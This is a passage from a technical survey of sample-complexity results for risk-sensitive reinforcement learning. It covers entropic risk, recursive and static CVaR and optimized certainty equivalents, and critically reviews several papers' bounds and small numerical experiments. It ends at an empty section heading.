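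D/Z^π ≤ √( v · E[Σ_h 1/n_h] ), where v = Var(exp(βR)) / E[exp(βR)]².

Here n_h is the number of earlier visits to the pair that the policy meets at step h.

As long as the algorithm has not stopped, the ratio D/Z⁺ exceeds roughly |β|ε. Suppose that it runs for N episodes. Summing over them gives N|β|ε on one side. On the other, each of the SAH combinations of state, action and step contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is only logarithmic in N. The inequality becomes N|β|ε ≤ √(v · N · SAH), and hence

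N ≤ v · SAH/(β²ε²),

again up to logarithms and constants.

It remains to bound v. Let M = e^{|β|G_max}, where G_max is the largest total reward that any run can collect. The largest possible value of exp(βR) is at most M times the smallest, and rescaling does not affect v, so take exp(βR) to lie between 1 and M with mean μ. Its variance is at most (M − μ)(μ − 1), so

v ≤ (M − μ)(μ − 1)/μ² ≤ (M − 1)²/(4M).

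Essakine and Vernade use a bound four times as large, which changes only the constant. For large M, the bound is of order e^{|β|G_max}. The variance alone can be of order e^{2|β|G_max}, but dividing it by the squared mean halves the exponent.

The maximum occurs when exp(βR) takes only its two extreme values, with probability 1/(M + 1) on the larger. The larger value corresponds to a rare failure when β is negative and a rare success when β is positive. These are also the hardest cases in the lower-bound calculation, so the upper and lower bounds depend on the same quantity.

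Essakine and Vernade also interpret v as the chi-squared divergence between the distribution over runs that the learner samples from and the same distribution with each run reweighted in proportion to exp(βR). When v is large, the runs that determine the entropic value are rare in the data. For a policy that returns 9 or 10 with equal probability, v is only 0.21 at |β| = 1, although M is 22,026. The theorem's bound cannot use such small values of v because it has to hold for every policy that the algorithm might play.

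### Episode counts and lower-order terms

For small ε and large |β|G_max, the theorem gives

SAH e^{|β|G_max}/(β²ε²) episodes,

up to logarithms, which matches the lower bound. When |β|G_max is small, the exact factor (M − 1)²/M replaces the exponential, and as β goes to 0 the count approaches SAHG_max²/ε². This is at most the benchmark of SAH³/ε² for the mean.

With |β| = 1 and an episode of 10 steps that can each give a reward of 1, the exponential factor is 22,000, compared with 485 million from regret conversion. With |β| = 0.1 and an episode of 100 steps that gives a single reward of 1 at a goal, |β|H is again 10, but e^{|β|G_max} is only 1.1. The exact factor divided by β² is then 1.0, the same as for the mean of a return between 0 and 1.

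The second example describes only the limit of very small ε. The 1/n part of the bonus contains e^{|β|(H−h)}, and the proof bounds every remaining reward by 1. This leaves an additional term of order

e^{|β|H} S²AH²/(|β|ε).

With S = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.1, the leading term in the sparse-reward example is 400,000 episodes, but the additional term is almost 9 trillion. The leading term dominates only when ε is below about 5 × 10⁻⁹. The theorem holds for any ε up to 2/(|β|HS), which is close to the threshold where the leading term starts to dominate if G_max is close to H, but far above it here. Entropic-BPI uses H in its bonus so that it does not need G_max as an input. If G_max were known, the bonus could use it instead, which should also shrink the additional term.

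The theorem's bound also has very large constants, including (2765e²²)², which is about 10²⁶. It therefore establishes how the number of episodes grows, but it cannot be used to predict how many the algorithm will take.

### Regret, and the price of the criterion

If Entropic-BPI never stops, it becomes a regret-minimising algorithm. The loss in each episode is at most D/(|β|Z^π) for positive β, and summing the bound on this ratio gives a regret of order

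(1/|β|) √( ((M − 1)²/M) SAHK ) + (e^{|β|H}/|β|) S²AH,

up to logarithms. When G_max is of order H, the leading exponential is e^{|β|H/2}, and this term matches the regret lower bound. The proof does not convert the identification guarantee into a regret bound, which would give only K^{2/3}. It uses the certificate in every episode.

For the process in the table above, with G_max = 10, the leading term falls below KH after about 220,000 episodes, compared with 49 billion for Hu and Leung's general bound. The second term keeps the full factor e^{|β|H}, which raises this number to about 44 million. The second term stays larger than the leading term until K reaches e^{|β|H}S³AH, or about 9 billion.

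Essakine and Vernade defend entropic risk despite this exponential factor, partly by arguing that the exponent depends on G_max rather than H, and that G_max can stay constant as episodes grow longer. The additional term weakens this argument at practical accuracies, at least for the current algorithm.

The computational argument is stronger. One planning pass of Entropic-BPI for S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10 takes about 4,000 operations, while CVaR-UCBVI with fixed rewards and a grid of 1,000 budgets takes about 4 million. Essakine and Vernade also point to recent work that uses entropic policies to optimise quantiles and CVaR. They suggest combining that approach with their sampling method but give no sample bound for the combination. They know of no reward-free algorithm with guarantees for entropic risk.

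## Recursive risk measures with a generative model

Researchers have used the simulator mainly to study recursive risk in discounted processes. Rewards are again fixed numbers between 0 and 1, so all values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

### The plug-in method

The main algorithms share three steps and differ only in the risk measure:

1. Call the simulator N times for each state and action, NSA calls in total, and let P̂(s′ | s, a) be the fraction of those calls that returned s′.
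2. Start from Q = 0 and repeatedly replace Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + γρ(max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)), where ρ is the risk measure and s′ follows P̂.
3. Return the final Q, or the policy that takes the action with the highest Q in each state.

Step 2 relies on the two properties behind the sharper bound for budget grids: a higher return never has a lower risk value, and adding a constant to a return adds the same constant to its risk value. If two sets of next-state values differ by at most x, their risk values therefore also differ by at most x, or γx after discounting. Each round of step 2 thus multiplies the largest gap between Q and the optimal values of the estimated process by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 88 rounds reduce an initial error of at most 10 to below 0.001 without using new samples.

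The same contraction turns an error in one step into an error in the whole value. Let V* and Q* be the true optimal values, Q̂* the optimal values of the estimated process, and

e = max over s, a of | ρ_P(V*) − ρ_P̂(V*) |

the largest error from computing one risk value with P̂ in place of the true probabilities P. At any state and action, Q* and Q̂* differ by at most γe from using the wrong probabilities, plus γ times their own largest difference from using the wrong next-state values. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest difference over all states and actions,

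‖Q* − Q̂*‖ ≤ γe + γ‖Q* − Q̂*‖, and hence ‖Q* − Q̂*‖ ≤ γe/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, a one-step error of e = 0.01 becomes a total error of at most 0.09. V* does not depend on the samples, so standard concentration inequalities for averages bound e. If e is about c/√N with N samples per state-action pair, then N = c²/((1 − γ)²ε²) is enough to learn the value function to within ε.

For the mean return, c is of order 1/(1 − γ). The resulting (1 − γ)⁻⁴ dependence exceeds the benchmark by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) because the argument assumes the largest error at every step.

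### Entropic risk: removing the extra exponential

Mortensen and Talebi introduced the entropic version of this method, MB-RS-QVI, in 2025. Up to logarithms, their bound for value learning is

SA e^{2|β|/(1−γ)} / ((1 − γ)²β²ε²) calls,

while their lower bound contains e^{|β|/(1−γ)}. In October 2026, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, by Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, removed the extra exponential by analysing the same algorithm more carefully.

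Let Z = exp(βV*(s′)) be the exponential of the next state's value and μ its mean. The entropic value is (1/β) log μ, so an estimate μ̂ causes a one-step error of

(1/|β|) · | log(μ̂/μ) |.

Only the relative error in μ matters. Once μ̂ is within half of μ, the logarithm is at most 2|μ̂ − μ|/μ.

For negative β, Z lies between m = e^{−|β|/(1−γ)} and 1. For positive β, dividing Z by its largest possible value puts it in the same interval without changing the ratio. Hoeffding's inequality bounds |μ̂ − μ| by a multiple of (1 − m)/√N, and μ can be as small as m. Combining these worst cases gives a relative error of order (e^{|β|/(1−γ)} − 1)/√N, and squaring this gives the factor e^{2|β|/(1−γ)} in the earlier bound.

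The two worst cases cannot occur together. If μ is close to m, nearly all outcomes are close to m, and Z varies little. The Bhatia–Davis inequality, which Essakine and Vernade had used to bound the variance of exp(βR), makes this exact. It limits the variance of Z to

(1 − μ)(μ − m),

and Bernstein's inequality replaces the range of Z by its standard deviation, up to a term that shrinks like 1/N. The quantity to bound is therefore the variance divided by μ². As for exp(βR), it is at most (1 − m)²/(4m), which is about e^{|β|/(1−γ)}/4. At |β| = 1 and γ = 0.9, the standard deviation of Z is at most 74 times its mean, whereas the range divided by the smallest mean is 22,025.

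The table compares the rates for value learning, omitting constants, logarithms and powers of γ. The last column is for |β| = 1 and γ = 0.9.

| Result | Calls | Factor above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis | SA e^{2\|β\|/(1−γ)} / ((1 − γ)²β²ε²) | 2.2 million |
| October 2026 analysis | SA e^{\|β\|/(1−γ)} / ((1 − γ)²β²ε²) | 100 |
| Lower bound | SA e^{\|β\|/(1−γ)} / (β²ε²) | 1 |

The remaining gap for value learning is a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. As β goes to 0, the new upper bound tends to SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), which is again 1/(1 − γ) times the benchmark for the mean.

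The theorem has explicit constants. With S = 10, A = 4, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, it requires 1.7 trillion calls for |β| = 1 and 8.3 billion for |β| = 0.1. Unlike in the guarantee for Entropic-BPI, the 1/ε² term is the largest in both cases for every ε up to 10, the largest possible value.

### Why the finite-horizon proof does not carry over

Entropic-BPI avoids the polynomial loss through the variance identity for exp(βR), which needs a recursion that is linear in exp(βV). Under recursive entropic risk with discounting, the recursion for a fixed action is

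exp(βV(s)) = exp(βr) · ( E[exp(βV(s′))] )^γ.

The power γ is applied between successive expectations, so the law of total expectation no longer combines them into a single expectation over the whole run, and the variance identity fails as a result.

Bahrami and colleagues point to other obstacles. Essakine and Vernade's stopping argument works backwards from the last step of the episode, but a discounted process has no last step. Their confidence bounds also use separate data for each step, whereas a stationary process has the same transition probabilities at every step. Substituting 1/(1 − γ) for H in their theorem is therefore useful for comparing rates but does not prove a bound for the discounted case.

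### From accurate values to a good policy

For policy learning, both upper bounds have an additional factor of min{S, 1/(1 − γ)²}. The returned policy depends on the samples, and an inequality for fixed next-state values does not apply to values that depend on the same samples.

The proof has two ways around this. One is to estimate Q* accurately enough that acting on the estimate loses at most ε, which multiplies the number of samples by the factor 1/(1 − γ)² explained earlier. The other is to make the estimate accurate for every stationary deterministic policy at once. There are A^S such policies, and the number of samples depends on the logarithm of that count, S log A. With the theorem's constants and A = 4, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the second way needs fewer samples for up to about 1,300 states.

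A third way should remove the factor. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang used it for the mean return in 2020. To bound the error at a state s, they consider a modified process in which s has a fixed value u and no outgoing transitions. The optimal values of that process do not depend on the samples drawn at s, so the usual inequality applies to them. When u equals the estimated value of s, the modified and estimated processes have the same optimal values. That u is unknown, but checking a fine grid of values adds only a logarithmic factor. This construction uses only the two properties behind step 2, so it should also work for recursive entropic risk and CVaR. Policy learning would then need no more data than value learning, up to logarithmic factors, which is consistent with the equal lower bounds for the two tasks.

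### Recursive CVaR as planning for the worst transitions

For CVaR, the description as a reweighting of probabilities turns the Bellman equation into

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over P̄ of E_P̄[V(s′)],

where P̄ ranges over all distributions that give each next state at most 1/τ times its true probability. This is the equation of a robust decision process, in which the learner plans for the least favourable transition probabilities in a set around the true ones. If a disastrous next state has probability 0.02 and τ = 0.05, the learner plans as if the probability were 0.4.

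Deng and colleagues use this connection to analyse the plug-in method, which they call ICVaR-VI. Once the least favourable probabilities are fixed, the objective is an ordinary expected discounted reward, and much of the theory for the mean applies again. By the formula for CVaR as a maximum over b, the one-step error is at most 1/τ times the largest error in an expected shortfall. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the latter by about 1/((1 − γ)√N), and the contraction adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ). This gives a policy within ε of optimal after

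SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²) calls,

up to logarithms. The proof applies the inequality to the returned policy without accounting for that policy's dependence on the samples. The modified process above should close this gap at the same rate.

When τ is at least γ, Deng and colleagues improve the rate to SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), which matches the benchmark for the mean. Reweighting then shifts a probability of at most (1 − γ)/γ at each step, or 0.11 at γ = 0.9. Over the effective horizon of 10 steps, these shifts add up to about 1, so the least favourable process stays close enough to the true one for the variance argument to work. The condition covers only nearly risk-neutral learners, since τ must be at least 0.99 when γ = 0.99.

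Their lower bound, for γ above 1/2 and ε up to a constant times 1/(1 − γ), is

(1 − γτ)SA / ((1 − γ)⁴τε²).

The hard problem has a waiting state with no reward and a goal state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the waiting state, the learner chooses between two actions, each of which either moves it to the goal state or leaves it where it is. The probability of staying is slightly below τ. For example, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0.05, it can be 0.0475 for one action and 0.048 for the other. In a real run, the learner usually leaves after one step, but reweighting multiplies the probabilities of staying by 20, to 0.95 and 0.96. The learner therefore plans for an average wait of 20 or 25 steps, and the values of the two actions are 3.10 and 2.65.

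A difference of 0.0005 in a probability changes the value by 0.46. If the learner had only one attempt to reach the rewarding state, the change would be 0.09. The repeated attempts cause the extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) compared with the mean. When τ is at least γ, 1 − γτ cancels this factor, and the lower bound matches the improved upper bound.

The proof puts the hard choice in a single state and assumes that the learner samples all state-action pairs equally often. Copying the waiting state, as Mortensen and Talebi do in their lower bounds, should give the factor SA for other learners too. For fixed τ below γ, the upper and lower bounds have the same rate in S, A, ε and the horizon. When τ is small, they differ by a factor of about 1/τ.

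### One bound for all OCEs

Mortensen and Talebi analyse the plug-in method for every OCE at once, in their paper on that family. Two OCE values with the same utility u but different probabilities P and P̂ differ by at most

max over b of | E_P[u(V − b)] − E_P̂[u(V − b)] |.

Here b lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and u(V − b) is never larger in size than |u(−1/(1 − γ))|. Hoeffding's inequality and the contraction then give

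SA · u(−1/(1 − γ))² / ((1 − γ)²ε²) calls

for value learning, and another factor of 1/(1 − γ)² for policy learning. The table shows what this means at γ = 0.9.

| Risk measure | Size of u(−10) | Calls relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 60 | 36 |
| CVaR, τ = 0.05 | 200 | 400 |
| Entropic risk, β = −1 | 22,025 | 4.9 million |
| Worst possible return | infinite | no bound |

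For entropic risk, this reproduces the first analysis of MB-RS-QVI, including its doubled exponent, because both combine the largest range with the smallest mean. For CVaR, it gives the same value-learning rate as the Hoeffding argument above, SA/((1 − γ)⁴τ²ε²).

### One factor of 1/τ or two

Deng and colleagues' lower bound contains 1/τ and their upper bound 1/τ². Mortensen and Talebi's paper on OCEs contains a lower bound of

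SA / ((1 − γ)²τ²ε²)

for CVaR, for ε below a threshold that depends on τ and the horizon. The abstract of the May 2026 version calls 1/τ² the correct dependence. Mortensen and Talebi repeat in the abstract for the Reinforcement Learning Conference of August 2026 that their lower bound scales as τ⁻².

The proof does not establish this for small τ. Each hard state-action pair leads to a rewarding state with probability p or slightly more, and otherwise fails, leading to a state that never gives reward. As in the static case, the CVaR is 0 if the failure probability exceeds τ. The proof needs this probability to be at most τ but sets it to (1 − τ)/2, which is small enough only when τ is at least 1/3. At τ = 0.05 the failure probability is 0.475, so both problems have value 0 and the learner has no difference in value to detect. The proof is sound for τ of at least 1/3, but in that range 1/τ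 and 1/τ² differ by at most a factor of 3.

Setting the failure probability to τ/2 repairs the construction for all τ. The bound is proportional to the variance of a single success-or-failure outcome, which is then about τ/2 instead of about 1/4. This cancels one factor of 1/τ, so the lower bound becomes SA/((1 − γ)²τε²).

Another construction might still give 1/τ², but a short calculation speaks against it. Chen's zero-budget argument also works for a single step. With next-state values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), it limits the expected shortfall at the best b to τ/(1 − γ), and hence the variance of the shortfall to τ/(1 − γ)². By Bernstein's inequality, the error in the expected shortfall is about √(τ/N)/(1 − γ), and dividing by τ gives a one-step error of

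1 / ((1 − γ)√(τN)).

The best b under the estimated probabilities depends on the samples, but a grid over b handles this and adds only a logarithmic factor. The second term in Bernstein's inequality is of lower order for every ε up to 1/(1 − γ). The contraction then gives a bound of SA/((1 − γ)⁴τε²) calls to the generative model for value learning.

The table lists the rates per state-action pair at γ = 0.9, in multiples of 1/ε² and without constants or logarithms.

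| Result | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, Deng and colleagues | 4 million | 10 billion |
| Upper bound, Bernstein calculation | 200,000 | 10 million |
| Lower bound, Deng and colleagues | 191,000 | 10 million |
| Lower bound as stated by Mortensen and Talebi | 40,000 | 100 million |

In the last column, the stated lower bound is ten times the calculated upper bound. Their value-learning theorem gives the same rate, so the conflict doesn't come from comparing different tasks. At a fixed γ, the two bounds cannot both hold once τ is far enough below (1 − γ)².

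If the calculation is right, the correct dependence is 1/τ, and Deng and colleagues' lower bound is tight up to logarithms and a factor of 1/(1 − γτ), which is at most 2 for τ up to 1/2. However, neither paper contains the sharper upper bound, and the published claims still conflict.

### Utilities that no amount of data can handle

The general bound is finite whenever u is finite everywhere. Mortensen and Talebi prove that this condition is also necessary, except for utilities that reduce the OCE to the mean.

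Take u(t) = log(1 + t), which is −∞ for t ≤ −1, and γ = 0.9. Suppose an action leads with probability p to a state with reward 1 at every step, and otherwise to a state with reward 0 at every step. If p = 1, the value of the action is 9. If p < 1, b must be less than 1, because otherwise the utility of reaching the zero-reward state would be −∞. The value is then below 0.9 × (1 + log 10) ≈ 3.0, however close p is to 1.

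A tiny failure probability makes the value jump but barely changes the data, so a learner that has seen only successes cannot rule it out. With δ = 0.05, the learner needs about 2.3 million samples to rule out a failure probability of one in a million, and 2.3 billion to rule out one in a billion. No finite number of samples is enough for every process, and for a small enough ε the learner fails on some of them. The construction has only one random step, so the result also holds for static OCEs.

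The exception is utilities with u(t) = t for all t ≥ 0. Setting b to the smallest possible return then gives the mean. No OCE exceeds the mean, so the OCE equals it whatever the shape of u below zero.

As τ goes to 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. This is an OCE whose utility is 0 for t ≥ 0 and −∞ for t < 0, so no learner can handle it for all processes. It becomes learnable if every next state that can occur has probability at least p_min. For τ ≤ p_min, the one-step CVaR is then the lowest next-state value, and Deng and colleagues call the resulting problem worst-path reinforcement learning.

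The learner then only has to see every possible next state once. Deng and colleagues show that

(2/p_min)(1 + 2 log(SA/δ))

calls per pair suffice, and they prove a lower bound of order SA/p_min in total. With p_min = 0.01, S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2,900 calls per pair. Neither ε nor γ appears in the formula, because the minimum is exact as soon as the learner has seen all the next states. A learner that knows only that p_min is at least τ can use τ in its place.

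### What the simulator saves

Recursive CVaR is far harder to learn from episodes than with a generative model. Consider a chain of states in which each step leads to the next link with probability τ = 0.05 and otherwise to a safe state that pays 1 at every later step. At each link, the worst 5% of outcomes is moving to the next link, so the recursive value at the start depends only on what happens at the end of the chain. If the learner's only choice comes after four steps, it reaches that choice once in 160,000 episodes on average, whereas a generative model can sample it with one call.

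Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem for episodes of H steps. Their algorithm ICVaR-RM plans backwards with the estimated CVaR of the next state's value and adds a bonus of (H/τ)√(L/n), where n is the number of visits to the state-action pair and L a logarithm. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most

min{ 1/√w, 1/√(τ^{H−1}) } · HS√(HAK)/τ.

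Here w is the smallest positive probability with which any policy visits any state at any step. The first factor arises because the loss depends on how often the learner would visit each state under the least favourable transitions, which can be up to 1/τ^{H−1} times as often as under the real ones. For H = 10 and τ = 0.05, the second expression in the minimum is about 716,000. Under static CVaR, the ratio of visit frequencies is at most 1/τ.

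Du and colleagues also give an identification algorithm, ICVaR-BPI. When 1/τ^{H−1} is the smaller term, converting the regret bound gives

S²AH³ / (τ^{H+1}ε²) episodes.

Deng and colleagues list this rate with one more factor of H, to make it comparable with their own. They also list a lower bound of A/(τ^{H−1}ε²), so exponential growth in H is unavoidable online in the worst case, whereas the simulator bounds are polynomial in 1/τ and the horizon. At τ = 1 the regret bound becomes HS√(HAK), which is √(HS) times the best bound for the mean.

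In the worst-path limit, the regret of Du and colleagues' algorithm MaxWP does not grow with K. Identification is harder because the learner cannot compute a confidence interval for a minimum when a worse, unseen next state may exist, so it does not know when to stop. Du and colleagues leave this problem open, but a learner with a simulator can solve it if it knows p_min.

Two papers extend the online regret analysis beyond CVaR. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, cover the OCE family. Deng and colleagues convert their lower bound for CVaR to SA/((1 − γ)³τε²), but the corresponding upper bound still grows exponentially with the horizon. Liang and Luo (2024), in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, study recursive risk measures whose value changes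 at most in proportion to a change in the distribution of returns.

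## Numerical experiments

The constants in most of the bounds above are too large to predict how many episodes an algorithm will use. A simulation gives that number for one problem. It can also show whether the number moves in the predicted direction when τ, β or the grid spacing changes.

An experiment that raises |β| on a fixed problem can't establish a rate, because a lower bound refers to the hardest problem for each choice of parameters. Under entropic risk, that problem has a failure probability of about e^{−|β|H}, so it changes with β. As |β| grows, the experiment moves away from the worst case and may show slower growth than the theorem gives, even if the theorem is exact.

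The table lists six studies, most of them on very small problems. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed experiment with static CVaR.

| Study | Criterion | Test problem | Data per run | Runs | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muni and colleagues | Static CVaR | 20 cells, 4 actions | 75,000 episodes | 10 | Plots |
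| Essakine and Vernade | Entropic, risk-seeking | 8 states, 2 actions | Up to 10 million episodes for regret | 15 for stopping times, not stated for regret | Plots |
| Mortensen and Talebi | Recursive entropic | 8 states, 2 actions | 160 to 1,600 simulator calls | 1,000 | Plot |
| Ni and colleagues | Static CVaR, reward-free | 441 cells, 4 actions | 30,000 transitions | Not stated | Four errors |
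| Du and colleagues | Recursive CVaR | 13 states, 5 actions | 10,000 episodes | 20 | Plots |
| Keramati and colleagues | Static CVaR | 25-state chain, two medical simulators | Varies | 10 | Plots, one table |

### Static CVaR on a grid world

In Muni and colleagues' experiment, a robot crosses a 4 × 5 grid. The reward is −1 for each move, −10 for crater cells, and 0 after the robot reaches the goal, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips, usually sideways. The robot can take a corridor along the bottom or a longer route with less risk of slipping into a crater.

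In Bäuerle and Ott's recursion, the learner receives a signal only at the end of a run, but a discounted run has no end. A planner that starts from a table of zeros gets zeros back forever. Muni and colleagues spread the signal over the steps. Let z be the robot's allowance, the discounted cost it can still pay before a shortfall begins (this is the budget with its sign reversed). A move with reward r then earns

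min(0, z + r) − min(0, z),

and the allowance becomes (z + r)/γ. With an allowance of 3, a move that costs 1 earns 0. With an allowance of 0.4, the same move earns −0.6. Once the allowance is used up, every cost counts in full, and the robot minimises its expected cost from there on.

The grid has 5,000 allowances between −110 and 110, a spacing of 0.044. The full table has 400,000 entries. Muni and colleagues fill it in by value iteration, which uses the transition probabilities, and separately by Q-learning, which learns from episodes. Each observed move updates the entries for all 5,000 allowances. The risk level affects only the choice of starting allowance, so one table serves all 12 levels they test, from τ = 0.01 to τ = 1. They then play each policy for 10,000 episodes.

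As τ falls, the worst returns improve and the robot enters craters less often. For small τ, both methods achieve a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral policy. Their results agree closely except for τ between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switches from the corridor to the longer route and Q-learning varies more between runs. Near the switch, the two routes should have almost the same CVaR, so a small estimation error can change the route with little effect on the CVaR. The paper gives these results only as plots. At τ = 0.01 the measured CVaR is the average of just 100 episodes, so small differences there are unreliable.

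Q-learning reaches the values from value iteration after about 50,000 training iterations. The paper doesn't define an iteration. The pseudocode counts single moves, but the training length of 75,000 is in episodes, so an iteration is probably an episode. This result is weak evidence about exploration, because training episodes start from random safe cells and the probability of a random action falls from 1 to 0.1 over 100 million steps. If those steps are moves, then even with 150 moves per episode the probability is still about 0.9 at the end of training. The learner then moves almost at random over 20 cells, which is closer to sampling from a simulator than to the online problem that CVaR-UCBVI solves.

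### How accuracy changed with the grid

Muni and colleagues prove that, for a grid spacing of Δ, the planned policy's CVaR is within γΔ/((1 − γ)τ) of the optimum. For their grid this is 0.4/τ, or 7.9 at τ = 0.05 and 40 at τ = 0.01. Seven moves are enough to cross the map from corner to corner, and their discounted cost is only 5.2 if the robot avoids the craters, so the bound gives little information at these risk levels. The shift argument used earlier for rounded rewards gives a better bound. Rounding the allowance at every step changes the discounted return of any run by at most γΔ/(1 − γ), and so changes the CVaR by at most 0.4 at every τ.

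To measure the error, the paper runs value iteration once with allowances rounded down and once with allowances rounded up. The true optimum lies between the two results, so the gap between them bounds the error without a reference solution. As the grid becomes finer, both curves approach a reference that uses 10,000 allowances, and the lower curve stays below the upper one. The plots confirm that accuracy improves, but the paper does not report the sizes of the gaps. Without them, a reader cannot check whether halving the spacing halves the error, or whether the error grows as τ falls, which the published bound allows but the shift argument rules out.

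### Entropic risk on eight states

Essakine and Vernade test Entropic-BPI on a staircase with six steps, a goal and a pit. The safe action moves one step at a time. The risky action jumps ahead, but from the first step it ends in the pit with probability 0.95. Another risky action, a dash from the fifth step to the goal, fails with probability 0.85. The goal gives a reward of 1 at every remaining time step. All runs use positive β, so the experiment covers only risk-seeking learners, not risk-averse ones.

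Essakine and Vernade first measure how many episodes the algorithm plays before it stops, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. They raise β from 2.5 to 4.5 with episodes of 7 steps, and separately raise the episode length from 5 to 17 steps with β = 0.5. In both cases, the average stopping time grows roughly linearly on a logarithmic scale, and they call the growth with β consistent with an exponential. The slope changes as β rises, which they attribute to changes in the learned policy and hence in v, the relative variance of exp(βR).

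The measured growth with β doesn't test the leading term of the bound, because the relative variance v stays small on the staircase. A policy there gambles at most twice, so its best outcome has a probability p of at least 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075. The mean of exp(βR) is at least p times its largest value, so v is at most 1/p − 1, or about 132, however large β is. The worst-case value of v in the theorem rises from about 67,000 to 1.5 billion over the same sweep. The measured growth more likely comes from the 1/n part of the bonus, which contains e^{β(H−h)} whatever the transition probabilities are.

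The runs show how loose the theorem's constants are. These constants reach about 10²⁶, and no computer could play that many episodes, yet the algorithm stopped in every trial.

For regret, Essakine and Vernade compare a version of Entropic-BPI that never stops with RSVI, RSQ, RSVI2, RSQ2, Hu and Leung's algorithm and three variants of Liang and Luo's approach. Entropic-BPI has the lowest regret at β = 1, 2, 3 and 4 over up to 10 million episodes. They don't report the number of runs or the episode length for this comparison. If episodes have 7 steps, the leading term of the regret bound at β = 4 is about 180 million even without its constants, while no learner's regret can exceed 50 million. The ranking is useful evidence about these algorithms on this staircase, but it can't confirm the improved exponent.

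### MB-RS-QVI on RiverSwim

Mortensen and Talebi use RiverSwim, a standard chain in which swimming left is easy and gives a reward of 0.05 at the left end, while swimming right is unreliable and gives a reward of 1 at the right end. Their version has 8 states and γ = 0.95. They call the simulator between 10 and 100 times for each state-action pair and plot the error of the returned policy, averaged over 1,000 runs, for β = 0, −1 and −1.25.

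The number of calls needed for a given accuracy rises as the learner becomes more risk-averse, and even the small change in β from −1 to −1.25 has a large effect. The theorems also predict a large effect. For this change, the first analysis of MB-RS-QVI allows the number of calls to grow by a factor of 14,000, while the bound in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* allows a factor of 95, the same as the lower bound. The paper doesn't report error values, so a reader can't compute the measured factor. RiverSwim need not match either factor, since its transition probabilities stay the same when β changes.

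The largest dataset has 1,600 calls, far below the worst-case lower bound of about 8 billion for β = −1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants. Mortensen and Talebi don't compare against any other algorithm. They also report the error of the policy but not of the estimated values, so the experiment can't show whether policy learning needs more data than value learning.

### Reward-free exploration

Ni and colleagues test their method on a 21 × 21 grid with episodes of 20 steps, where a move succeeds with probability 0.95. The learner collects 1,500 episodes (30,000 transitions) without rewards, then plans for two reward functions. The first is 1 at a single cell and 0 elsewhere. The second is 1 at that cell, 0 in a strip and 0.5 everywhere else. The target accuracy is 0.1.

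| Rewards | τ | CVaR, true transitions | CVaR, estimated transitions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.05 | 4.308 | 4.258 | 0.05 |
| Single goal | 0.95 | 4.960 | 4.954 | 0.006 |
| Goal and strip | 0.05 | 1.852 | 1.829 | 0.023 |
| Goal and strip | 0.95 | 1.993 | 1.990 | 0.003 |

All four differences are below 0.1, after far fewer episodes than the theory requires. At τ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 5 × 10¹⁵ episodes, ignoring constants, and the worst-case lower bound is about 6 × 10¹¹. Fewer episodes suffice partly because each cell leads only to its neighbours, so the wide next-state distributions that produce the factor S² never occur.

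The errors at τ = 0.05 are about 8 times those at τ = 0.95. For a fixed dataset, the upper bound changes by a factor of 19 between these two levels and the lower bound by a factor of 4.4. These errors are the only printed numbers in the six studies that we can compare with a predicted dependence on τ, and they are weak evidence because the paper gives only two risk levels and doesn't state the number of runs. The values for the second reward function also don't fit its description. A learner that stays away from the strip collects 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a return of 10, but the table gives a CVaR below 2.

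If the learner follows the stated formulas, the run doesn't test the exploration rule. With 441 states, the error estimate for a state, action and step stays at its maximum until the learner has visited that combination about 2,600 times. This never happens in 1,500 episodes, so all actions tie and the tie-breaking rule decides where the learner goes. The run is also an easy case for the discretised planner, because all rewards are 0, 0.5 or 1 and any grid that contains 0.5 adds no rounding error. The paper doesn't state the grid spacing it uses.

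### Recursive CVaR in layers

Du and colleagues' problem has one start state and four later layers of three states, with rewards 1, 0 and 0.4. Four of the five actions lead to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. The fifth leads to 0.4 with probability 0.999 and to 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.05, the recursive value of a step is 0 for the four risky actions and 0.392 for the safer one. The mean rewards are 0.5 and 0.3996, so a risk-neutral learner chooses a risky action.

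ICVaR-RM has much lower regret than EULER, which optimises the mean, and RSVI2, which uses entropic risk. EULER's regret should be large because it optimises a different objective and loses about 1.57 per episode once it has learned to gamble. Keramati and colleagues omit such comparisons from their experiments because they consider them uninformative.

Du and colleagues also vary τ, δ and the problem size. They write that regret rises with τ and δ, and that this matches their theorem, but their bound falls as either rises. For this problem, the bound should be about six times as large at τ = 0.05 as at τ = 0.15. Either their statement about the trend is a mistake or the measurements contradict the bound.

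At τ = 0.05, the printed bonus also keeps the estimated value of a last-layer action at its cap of 5 until the learner has tried that action in the same state about 9,000 times. With 10,000 episodes, all the value estimates that matter for the choice stay at the cap, so tie-breaking determines every action. The good results therefore suggest that the experiment used a smaller bonus or a lucky tie-breaking rule, but neither appears in the description of the experiment.

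### Larger simulators

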